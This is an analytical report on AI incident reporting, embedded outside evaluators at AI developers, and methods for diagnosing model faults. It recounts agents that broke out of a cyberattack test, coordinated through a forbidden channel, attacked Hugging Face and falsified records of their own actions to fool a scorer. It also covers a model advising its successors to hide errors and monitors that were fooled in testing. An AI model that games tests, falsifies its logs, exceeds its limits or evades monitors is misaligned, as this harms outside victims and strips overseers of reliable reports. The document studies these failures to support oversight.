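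The objections are strongest for near misses. Suppose that the roughly 30 accounts Parnes counted had all been harmful, and that near misses were 300 times as common, as the highest estimate from other industries suggests. Developers would then have filed about 9,000 reports in four months, or more than 70 a day, and an office with a dozen staff could not investigate them. The true number may be far smaller, but nobody knows, and a vague duty encourages companies to report everything to protect themselves. Officials would learn to ignore a flood of trivial reports, as they would an indicator with a high false alarm rate. A tiered rule avoids most of this. Developers could promptly report any near miss in which only luck or a last safeguard prevented harm to outsiders, and send quarterly totals for the rest, divided by the number of agent runs.

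Another objection is that wider reporting could punish the companies that look hardest for incidents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, disclosed what it found, and was rebuked by the Philadelphia police. A nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI says the case has no merit. A competitor that never searched its records would have had no findings from them to be criticized for. If reporting an incident brings a fine or a lawsuit and not knowing about it brings no penalty, companies have a reason to search less, and a stricter duty to report could lengthen the detection delay.

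GovAI's safe harbours are meant to address this, and confidential reporting in aviation shows that protecting people from punishment can bring in far more reports. But aviation's system mostly protects individual pilots and controllers. A company with billions in revenue could use such protection to avoid paying for damage, so a safe harbour should cover penalties from the regulator and leave victims free to sue. It should also apply only to reports filed within a few days of discovery, by developers that can show they were monitoring. A trial, as GovAI suggests, would show whether companies report more, which nobody can predict from the experience of airlines.

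Independent investigation matters because the developer's first account may be wrong, as Anthropic's was in July. Anthropic corrected its account and has since given METR wide access to examine the incidents. A company under more commercial pressure might have kept to the more comfortable explanation. Investigations take time, however, and one can outlast the model it concerns. GovAI would therefore reserve them for serious cases, and someone will have to define "serious" before the next such case occurs.

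Attribution is the hardest to achieve. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. If the agent had carried a reliable label, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI at once instead of waiting for OpenAI to work out that the agent was its own. But an escaped agent may not keep its label, and anyone who runs an open model can remove one. The developer's records of outgoing traffic would be harder for the agent to avoid, but the victim would have to know which developer to ask.

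## Getting information through relationships with developers

Even an outsider who knows which developer to ask depends on that developer to answer. Developers see several things long before anyone else does: how a model behaves in training, what unreleased models can do, what agents do when staff use them, and how fast research is moving. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from the user. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and the speed-up in its research was hard to see without them.

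Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could sabotage its successor while both are still inside the company. Much of the risk also depends on the company's conduct, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and no test of the model can reveal that. Testing the final version would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the incidents of 2026 support it.

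Outsiders can't set up such access quickly once a crisis has begun, because they have to agree on confidentiality terms, pass security checks and learn which records exist. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports when it began studying research speed there on 12 August. It published on 5 November, 85 days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is slightly longer than the two and a half months the regulator took to learn of the danger in the example of agents that conceal their mistakes. An evaluator with no existing relationship would probably need more time.

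### Six channels

| Channel | What outsiders see | How early | Who may publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by a government institute | Early or near-final models and their safeguards | Usually before release | The institute and the company, within their agreement | Taxpayers |
| Embedded evaluators | Training records, internal models, some staff | During development | The evaluators, subject to redaction | Donors or the company |
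| Investigation after an incident | Transcripts and staff linked to the event | After the harm | The investigators, subject to redaction | Mostly donors |
| Sharing among developers | One another's released models; accounts of incidents | After release or after the event | Each developer | Each developer |
| Audit required by law | Whatever the law specifies | On the law's schedule | Depends on the law | Usually the audited company |
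| Staff who speak up | Anything they work on | Potentially before anyone else | The employee, at the risk of dismissal | The employee, if it costs the job |

OpenAI was among the first developers to sign voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, with access to non-public tools, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Weekly testing can cut the delay in detecting a problem to days. But these tests were for misuse by people, and a good result gives little information about whether a model has aims of its own.

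Private evaluators have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4. According to OpenAI, their tests of GPT-5 covered scheming, deception and cyberattack skill, among other things. Giving outsiders this access can also create risks beyond the developer's own operations. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test. The partners' ability to spot these incidents is a reason to use them, but the incidents also happened in their tests.

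Sharing among developers gives less warning. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, which OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. The tests covered only models that the public already had. Competitors have little reason to show one another models still in training. Accounts of incidents have been more useful, since OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records.

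Outside investigators see much more, but only after something has gone wrong. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have far worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones is critical of OpenAI, which its parent organisation is suing, but these admissions came from the investigators.

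Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs. Six people each reading 50 transcripts a day would need 470 working days, nearly two years, to read them all. Reviewers therefore have little choice but to use AI agents, and the developer often supplies the AI. METR used most of the free tokens it received from Anthropic for data analysis, so a model from the company under review probably did some of the work. This matters little for plotting test scores, but it would matter more for judging whether that model hides its faults.

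### What became of the September commitments

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

Anthropic began carrying out its commitment within five weeks. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues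 who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level of access, at which evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval, subject to redactions. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

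Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

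On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines the terms in OpenAI's announcement with those the evaluators published, including in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Question | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls? | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what staff tell it |
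| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
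| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training? | Researchers at OpenAI, using Goodfire's analysis software | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

This falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet staff it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

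In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Evaluators could learn a lot about one training run and still not know whether the company ignores its rules when a launch is late. The pilots also start slowly. Transluce will finish its on-site work around the middle of January, four months after Altman's pledge, which is long enough for the agents' time horizon to double at the middle pace.

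### What the accord and audit laws add

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord in late September. In it, President Trump encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, but it extends the idea of outside evaluation to companies that had made no promise like Amodei's. It also sets a lower standard, and a company could probably satisfy it with a narrow review by a friendly firm. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which OpenAI presents its four pilots as support for its commitments under the accord.

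A company can let a pilot lapse after an embarrassing finding, but it can't lawfully drop an audit required by a law such as Illinois's. How much the audit helps with early warning depends on whether it covers internal models and happens more than once a year.

Courts can also force companies to disclose information. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Parnes counted only about 30 disclosed accounts from all developers between July and October. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, and OpenAI can contest California's in court, but the gap suggests that developers leave a lot out of their voluntary disclosures.

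Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in her own name in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), doubts that auditors have much to audit yet. She points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. On this view, an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its procedures without learning whether the procedures make anyone safer. Such an audit would still have some value, because several of the 2026 incidents began with a setting that nobody had checked.

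### How access fails

Companies can narrow access without refusing it. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is smaller. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. An outsider would struggle to enforce this worthwhile promise, because training details are often both a trade secret and the best evidence of a model's faults.

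An evaluator's freedom to choose what it examines matters as much as the amount of access it gets. METR may set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run, but it can't choose a different run. Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined, so readers will at least know what Transluce could not examine.

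Evaluators may also depend on the company's goodwill. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for assessing risk, but it still relies on developers for access and tokens. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fee, but it has a reason to protect its partner's reputation. Goodfire had a different kind of tie to a developer, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. According to the same report, Goodfire turned the offer down.

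Staff give the earliest warning, but fear can silence them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes his account.

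Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right about the dismissals. The dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators either way, because an employee deciding whether to do so knows only that three people who worked on safety are gone. Apollo's terms also require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches its team without OpenAI's approval. Someone worried about a manager's decision could hardly raise it confidentially that way. METR's proposal to developers includes private interviews with staff.

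### Earlier warning or silence

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence that close relationships with developers bring earlier warning. METR compared the public and private versions of the August risk report with internal data and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a judgement nobody could have reached from released models alone.

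Smaller exercises were also useful. METR announced in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Even preparing for an outside reader helped, because Anthropic found the January break-in while doing so.

The argument that close relationships with developers keep evaluators quiet depends on how much the evaluators can't publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's report on research speed. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That argument is reasonable, but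 it also suits a company that was preparing to go public that month, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment in February and March, and redaction was lighter there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redactions were important to its conclusions. The difference suggests that companies are more secretive about how they make progress, which is the subject of the leading indicator that Sarma and colleagues recommended.

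METR depends on developers for access, but this doesn't seem to have made it reluctant to criticise them. In a review published in May, it criticised the analytical rigour of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. One relationship is weak evidence, though, and outsiders would not see criticisms that an evaluator decided not to make.

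How much the public can infer from a reviewer's silence depends on what the reviewer is allowed to publish. Suppose that a developer has a 20% chance of a serious hidden problem, and that reviewers would find such a problem 60% of the time. If they can publish freely, their silence lowers the probability to 9% (0.08 / 0.88). If the company can suppress half of what they find, silence lowers it only to 15% (0.14 / 0.94). If they can't publish anything critical, it stays at 20%, but people who don't know about this restriction might still believe it is 9%. A restricted reviewer can therefore leave people worse informed than no reviewer. Reviewers can avoid most of this problem if they have the right to say that a company has withheld something important, and METR, Apollo and Transluce all have some form of this right.

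Cotra would go further and have companies publish the evidence itself, because without settled methods readers cannot check an expert's opaque judgement. McCandlish's objection is strongest for evidence about what drives research speed and much weaker for transcripts of misbehaviour, which would help competitors little. Where publication would do harm, the complete findings can go to someone with the power to act. Transluce, for example, will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the organisation under review, and a government institute would be further removed from the company.

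### Judging an access arrangement

1. **Does access start during training and include internal models?** If evaluators see only the released version, they can't warn of anything that happens earlier.
2. **Who chooses what to examine?** Evaluators should be able to follow an unexpected lead outside the original scope, or at least publish that the company refused.
3. **Can staff speak to evaluators in private?** An arrangement that gives the company notice of every conversation will miss what staff are afraid to tell their managers.
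4. **Can the company block a conclusion?** Redactions should cover categories that both sides fixed in advance. Approval before publication is a veto.
5. **May evaluators describe what is missing?** They should be free to say how redactions and refused requests affected their findings. Without this right, a favourable report deserves little weight.
6. **Who receives the complete version?** At least one recipient should be able to make the company stop or change something, and should not report to its managers.
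7. **Who pays, and what other business do the two sides have?** Free computing time counts as support, and so does a joint sales operation.
8. **Are there enough people for the material?** Six people can examine a few questions closely. They can't vouch for a whole company.
9. **How quickly does a serious finding reach someone who can act?** Evaluators need a way to raise an alarm on the day they find a fault, well before their final report.
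10. **What happens after a critical report?** Access that the company can end at will is weaker than access with a fixed term, and a legal duty is stronger than either.

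## Diagnosing faults with methods that should work on stronger systems

An evaluator with good access can learn that a model has misbehaved, but the warning is more useful if people also know why. Fault diagnosis means understanding why a system misbehaved, well enough to predict when it will do so again. For example, when an agent leaves its test environment, its operator can shut it down. If an investigator then finds that agents of this kind leave whenever they get a task they cannot complete, the developer knows which other agents to watch and what to change.

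Stronger models will follow, so it matters whether a diagnostic method will still work on them, as well as what it finds in today's systems. Reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts is a good way to find its motives now, but it will fail if later models reason in a form people cannot read.

### The procedure

An investigator first preserves the exact version of the model, its instructions, the complete transcripts, the surrounding software and the network logs. At least one copy of this evidence should be kept out of the agent's reach so that the agent can't alter it.

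She then tries to reproduce the fault. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model with the same instructions may misbehave in one run but not the next. She repeats the run many times to get a failure rate she can compare with others.

To get the other rates, she changes one factor at a time, because changing several at once wouldn't show which one mattered. She might state the limits more plainly, replace an impossible task with a solvable one, or cut the agent off from other agents. If the rate falls, the factor she changed probably contributes to the fault.

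These experiments also help to separate three explanations that can look identical in a log.

| Explanation | What the agent is doing | Change that should lower the failure rate | What its written reasoning should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Acts on a false belief about the task or its limits | State the limits plainly | The mistaken belief |
| Gaming the test | Knows what people want but pursues the score | Close the gap between score and task | Awareness that the action is unintended; interest in the scoring |
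| Deliberate deception | Tries to make people believe something false | Convince it that people will check | Plans about what people will see |

A model's written reasoning is not enough by itself to diagnose a fault. For instance, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it believed its surroundings were simulated, which suggested a misunderstanding, but Anthropic later regretted relying so heavily on such statements. An explanation is much stronger if it also predicts which change will reduce the fault.

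The repair should address the cause. Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding, but they do little for an agent that knows the rule and breaks it. Finally, the investigator checks the repaired model on cases not used in the diagnosis, and tries the same repair on a stronger model.

### Six faults against none

Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports a task as finished when it isn't, and an investigator suspects that impossible tasks cause this. She runs the agent 50 times on an impossible task and gets 6 false reports. She then makes the task solvable, changes nothing else, and gets none in 50 runs.

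If the change made no difference, the six faults could have fallen anywhere among the 100 runs. The probability that all six would fall in the first 50 is

p = (50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) × (46/96) × (45/95) ≈ 0.013

Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about once in 75 attempts, so the impossible task probably contributes. This one-sided figure is valid only if she predicted the direction beforehand. Otherwise the probability doubles to 0.027.

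The result doesn't prove that solvable tasks are safe. By the rule of three, 50 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean runs. Fifty runs are also too few to find rare faults reliably, since a fault that occurs once in 100 runs has only a 40% chance of appearing. Four faults against none would have given a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

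The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that she made only one comparison. If the agents could exchange messages, one false report might have prompted the other five, and she would have one event instead of six. If she tested ten changes that had no effect, each in a separate experiment with six faults, the chance that at least one would look this convincing would be about one in eight.

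When an agent reports an impossible task as finished, an investigator doesn't yet know why. The agent may be trying to get the score, or it may have mistaken a partial result for success. To tell these apart, she could remove the score and see whether the false reports continue. She would need to repeat the test on other tasks and stronger models.

### METR's diagnosis of the Hugging Face agents

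METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is probably the most detailed public diagnosis of a control incident. It concerns the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July while taking OpenAI's test of cyberattack skill. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another through a channel they were not supposed to have, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity in that channel.

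About 1,200 agents used the channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers, with some agents counted in more than one category. When METR's AI analysts assigned each agent one main motive, about 60 of the 100 wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 wanted solutions or records. The second set of counts better measures how far one motive dominated, but the investigators did not have time to check either set carefully. The agents had been reading the same messages, so they may have copied one another's reasons.

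The evidence mostly supports gaming. The instructions allowed only one way to solve each task, and the agents often wrote that they were exceeding their limits. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the prescribed way, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received such a task by accident.

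A misunderstanding made it worse. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not submit these answers because they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI was running no such check, so the answers would have received full marks. Correcting this belief might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents would still have cheated and would have left less evidence of it.

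At least 20% of the agents also showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents falsified, all as small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents always meant to fool the automatic scorer. Plans to hide from people were rare and weak, though a few agents attached misleading descriptions to harmful material they sent to Hugging Face. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

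METR could not reproduce the fault or vary its conditions, the middle steps of the procedure, because about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers after the incident. METR's account of the cause therefore rests on what the agents wrote and did. A sensible experiment would run the model on solvable and impossible tasks, each with and without contact between agents. Changing one factor at a time from the original conditions could mislead. If the attack needed both an impossible task and contact with other agents, removing either would stop it, and each would look like the whole cause.

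Another weakness was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it summarised an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the act was malicious. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but was not confident it would have noticed.

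OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. A full diagnosis would cover all three, because the answers determine when the fault will return. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its findings.

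### Five conditions of transfer

A diagnostic method may rely on any of five conditions, and each could fail as systems become more capable:

- Readable reasoning: the system writes out its thinking in a form that people can follow, and its actions match what it writes.
- Reproducibility: the fault occurs often enough, in runs cheap enough, for people to repeat it.
- A human able to judge the output: somebody can tell a good result from a bad one.
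- Access to the internals: the investigator can examine the model's internal activity or retrain a copy of it.
- No adaptation: the system doesn't change its behaviour in response to the diagnosis, whether because it recognises the investigation or because training has favoured versions that pass.

| Method | Readable reasoning | Reproducibility | Human judge | Internals | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
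| Transcript analysis | Needs | Doesn't need | Needs | Doesn't need | Needs |
| Controlled variation | Doesn't need | Needs | Needs | Doesn't need | Needs |
| Interpretability | Doesn't need | Helps | Needs, to interpret what it finds | Needs | Helps |
| Deliberately flawed test models | Doesn't need | Needs | Helps | Needs | Needs |
| System-level hazard analysis | Doesn't need | Doesn't need | Needs, for the safeguards | Doesn't need | Helps |

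These ratings are rough judgements. Hazard analysis needs the least but also gives the least information about why a particular model misbehaved, so a method that needs little is not necessarily the best one.

### Transcript analysis

Transcript analysis is currently the most productive method and probably the one most likely to stop working. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review exposed many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

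METR (2026) has since tested how much monitoring depends on readable reasoning. A METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring system and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the employee almost immediately if they had also been reading the employee's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors. This conclusion holds only while models plan in writing that the monitors can follow.

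That condition is already weakening. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, and the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate this. If the trend continues, investigators of another incident like July's may have complete transcripts and still be unable to tell why the agents acted as they did.

Training can also make reasoning less honest. The July agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning, which the scorer they were guarding against could also have read. METR suspects this is partly because OpenAI tries not to train on models' written reasoning. If a developer punished models for suspicious thoughts, the models might stop writing them down, and the developer's monitors would then show a misleading improvement.

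### Controlled variation, interpretability and planted faults

Controlled variation doesn't require reading the model's thoughts, so, unlike transcript analysis, it should still work if models stop writing those thoughts down. One obstacle is how long the runs take. Many of the July agents ran for days, and 300 runs of two days each come to 600 days of agent time, before counting the thousands of other agents that made the episode possible. The investigator also has to recognise failures, which becomes difficult once the task is a month of research. The most serious problem is that models may behave differently when tested. Most of the models that Huang and colleagues tested could apparently tell when they were being watched, and a model that behaves well whenever it notices an experiment will show no faults under any variation.

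Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal activity, and related tools estimate which training examples contributed most to a behaviour. A model probably can't disguise its internal activity as easily as its written account. However, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay about catching and correcting misaligned models, acknowledges that some accuracy is lost when internal activity is translated into high-level concepts such as goals. A researcher may find a pattern that appears before every false report and still not know whether it represents an intention to deceive or simply a difficult task. Stronger models may also use concepts for which people have no name. Most outside evaluators can't examine a developer's models internally.

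Researchers can plant faults to test whether a method of diagnosis works, as well as to measure an indicator's hit and false alarm rates. Anthropic reports that in one trial, under fairly favourable circumstances, several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary tests would not easily show. It proposes a harder exercise, in which researchers who know every safeguard try to build a misaligned model that gets past all of them. If they succeed, the safeguards are inadequate, but if they fail, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because a model can be misaligned in far more ways than any team can try.

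Planted faults are also the best available test of whether diagnostic methods transfer to stronger systems. A developer can plant the same fault in each new generation of models and measure how often its methods still find it. Even if planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, a fall in the detection rate from one generation to the next would be a clear sign that a method is becoming less effective.

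### Hazard analysis: STAMP and STPA

All of these methods look for the cause inside the model. Safety engineers in aviation and other industries often look for it in the system around a component. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats an organisation and its machines as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, such as a manager or software, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within its safety limits, which can occur even when every part works as designed.

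The associated procedure, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control loops. Third, they identify how control could become unsafe, for example because someone takes an action too late or not at all. Finally, they describe what could cause each of these unsafe cases.

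The days before the Hugging Face attack show what this adds. According to METR, agents had gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems by 26 June and were already using it to leave one another messages. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused several evaluations, closed the hole the agents had used to gain those rights, and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and by the following evening agents were communicating again.

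An STPA analyst would treat the restart as an unsafe control action and ask what the people who approved it knew. The feedback that prompted the investigation was an outage, from which staff could infer a security hole, but not that agents were cooperating or that impossible tasks were driving them to cheat. METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so it is unclear whether the staff had seen the messages. Either way, the repair left both causes in place, and a study of the model alone could have missed how the decision to restart let them operate again.

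Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary frontier developer whose agents write its code, reconstructing its safeguards from public documents. They found four duties with no publicly named owner: maintaining the access rules, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. The researchers acknowledge that companies may well have assigned these duties internally, but outsiders can't check. The documents named somebody who could widen the use of a model before an audit but nobody who could narrow it. The researchers also questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time.

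This method should still work without readable reasoning or access to internals, since people can analyse who has the authority to stop a system without understanding the system itself. But its results depend on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of prompts for finding AI-related causes in a simple control loop. The researchers have not yet covered systems with several AI agents or systems that improve themselves. They consider it an open question, with no evidence available, whether the framework can be applied to AGI at all.

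There is also reason to expect trouble with stronger systems. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's book and written by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that an AI system can act on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it. Unlike a valve in a chemical plant, it could falsify the logs that an operator relies on, mislead managers or influence regulators. The analysis then becomes a security problem, because analysts have to assume that the feedback may be false. The July agents' falsified records are an early example, though trivial in scale.

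### Continuity and how far a repair carries

Google DeepMind's safety plan addresses the worry about transfer by assuming approximate continuity. If ability rises smoothly with the resources behind it, safety methods only have to work on the next few steps of scale, not on arbitrarily capable systems. Researchers can test the methods at each step and replace those that fail.

A method can fail abruptly even when ability grows smoothly. Suppose a method works only on models that don't recognise it, and that the odds of recognition quadruple with each generation, starting from a 5% chance. Over the next four generations the chance rises to 17%, 46%, 77% and 93%, by which point the method almost never works. A developer who had measured recognition would have had some notice at 17% and plenty of reason to act at 46%, while one who had tracked only ability would have seen steady growth.

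A design change can suddenly break a condition that a diagnostic method depends on. If a developer adopted a model that reasons without words, transcript analysis might become useless even while the model's test scores stayed on trend. If AI sped up AI research, researchers might have only months to replace a failed method.

Some evidence supports the more modest claim that a repair can carry over one step. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents repair ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and gaming of rewards, in small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from three to five tests. For each test the score was the share of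 the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (best possible score − old score)

The researchers scored each method by the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each test, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. This forced the agents to find repairs that worked across several tests. When the agents could optimise against a single test, their repairs did not generalise.

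For all ten faults, the leading repair also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement held when researchers applied a chosen repair for each fault to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. It also held in most conversations of up to five turns in which an auditing system tried to provoke the fault.

On the seven faults for which people had submitted ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The study cautions that the people could not revise their ideas, and that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. If 150 equally good methods had scores that differed only by noise, the one with the best score would look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was.

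This is good evidence for the last two steps of the procedure but very little for the earlier ones, because people had already identified the ten faults and built tests for them. By contrast, nobody had a test for 1,200 agents cooperating over several days. A factor of 4.7 in size is also small compared with the gap between a 2-billion-parameter model and a frontier model. Chen and colleagues did run their agents on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and succeeded on all ten faults together, but those agents searched for new repairs, so the result doesn't show that the old ones transfer. Probably none of the repaired models could have hidden a fault from its repairer.

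### Bumpers

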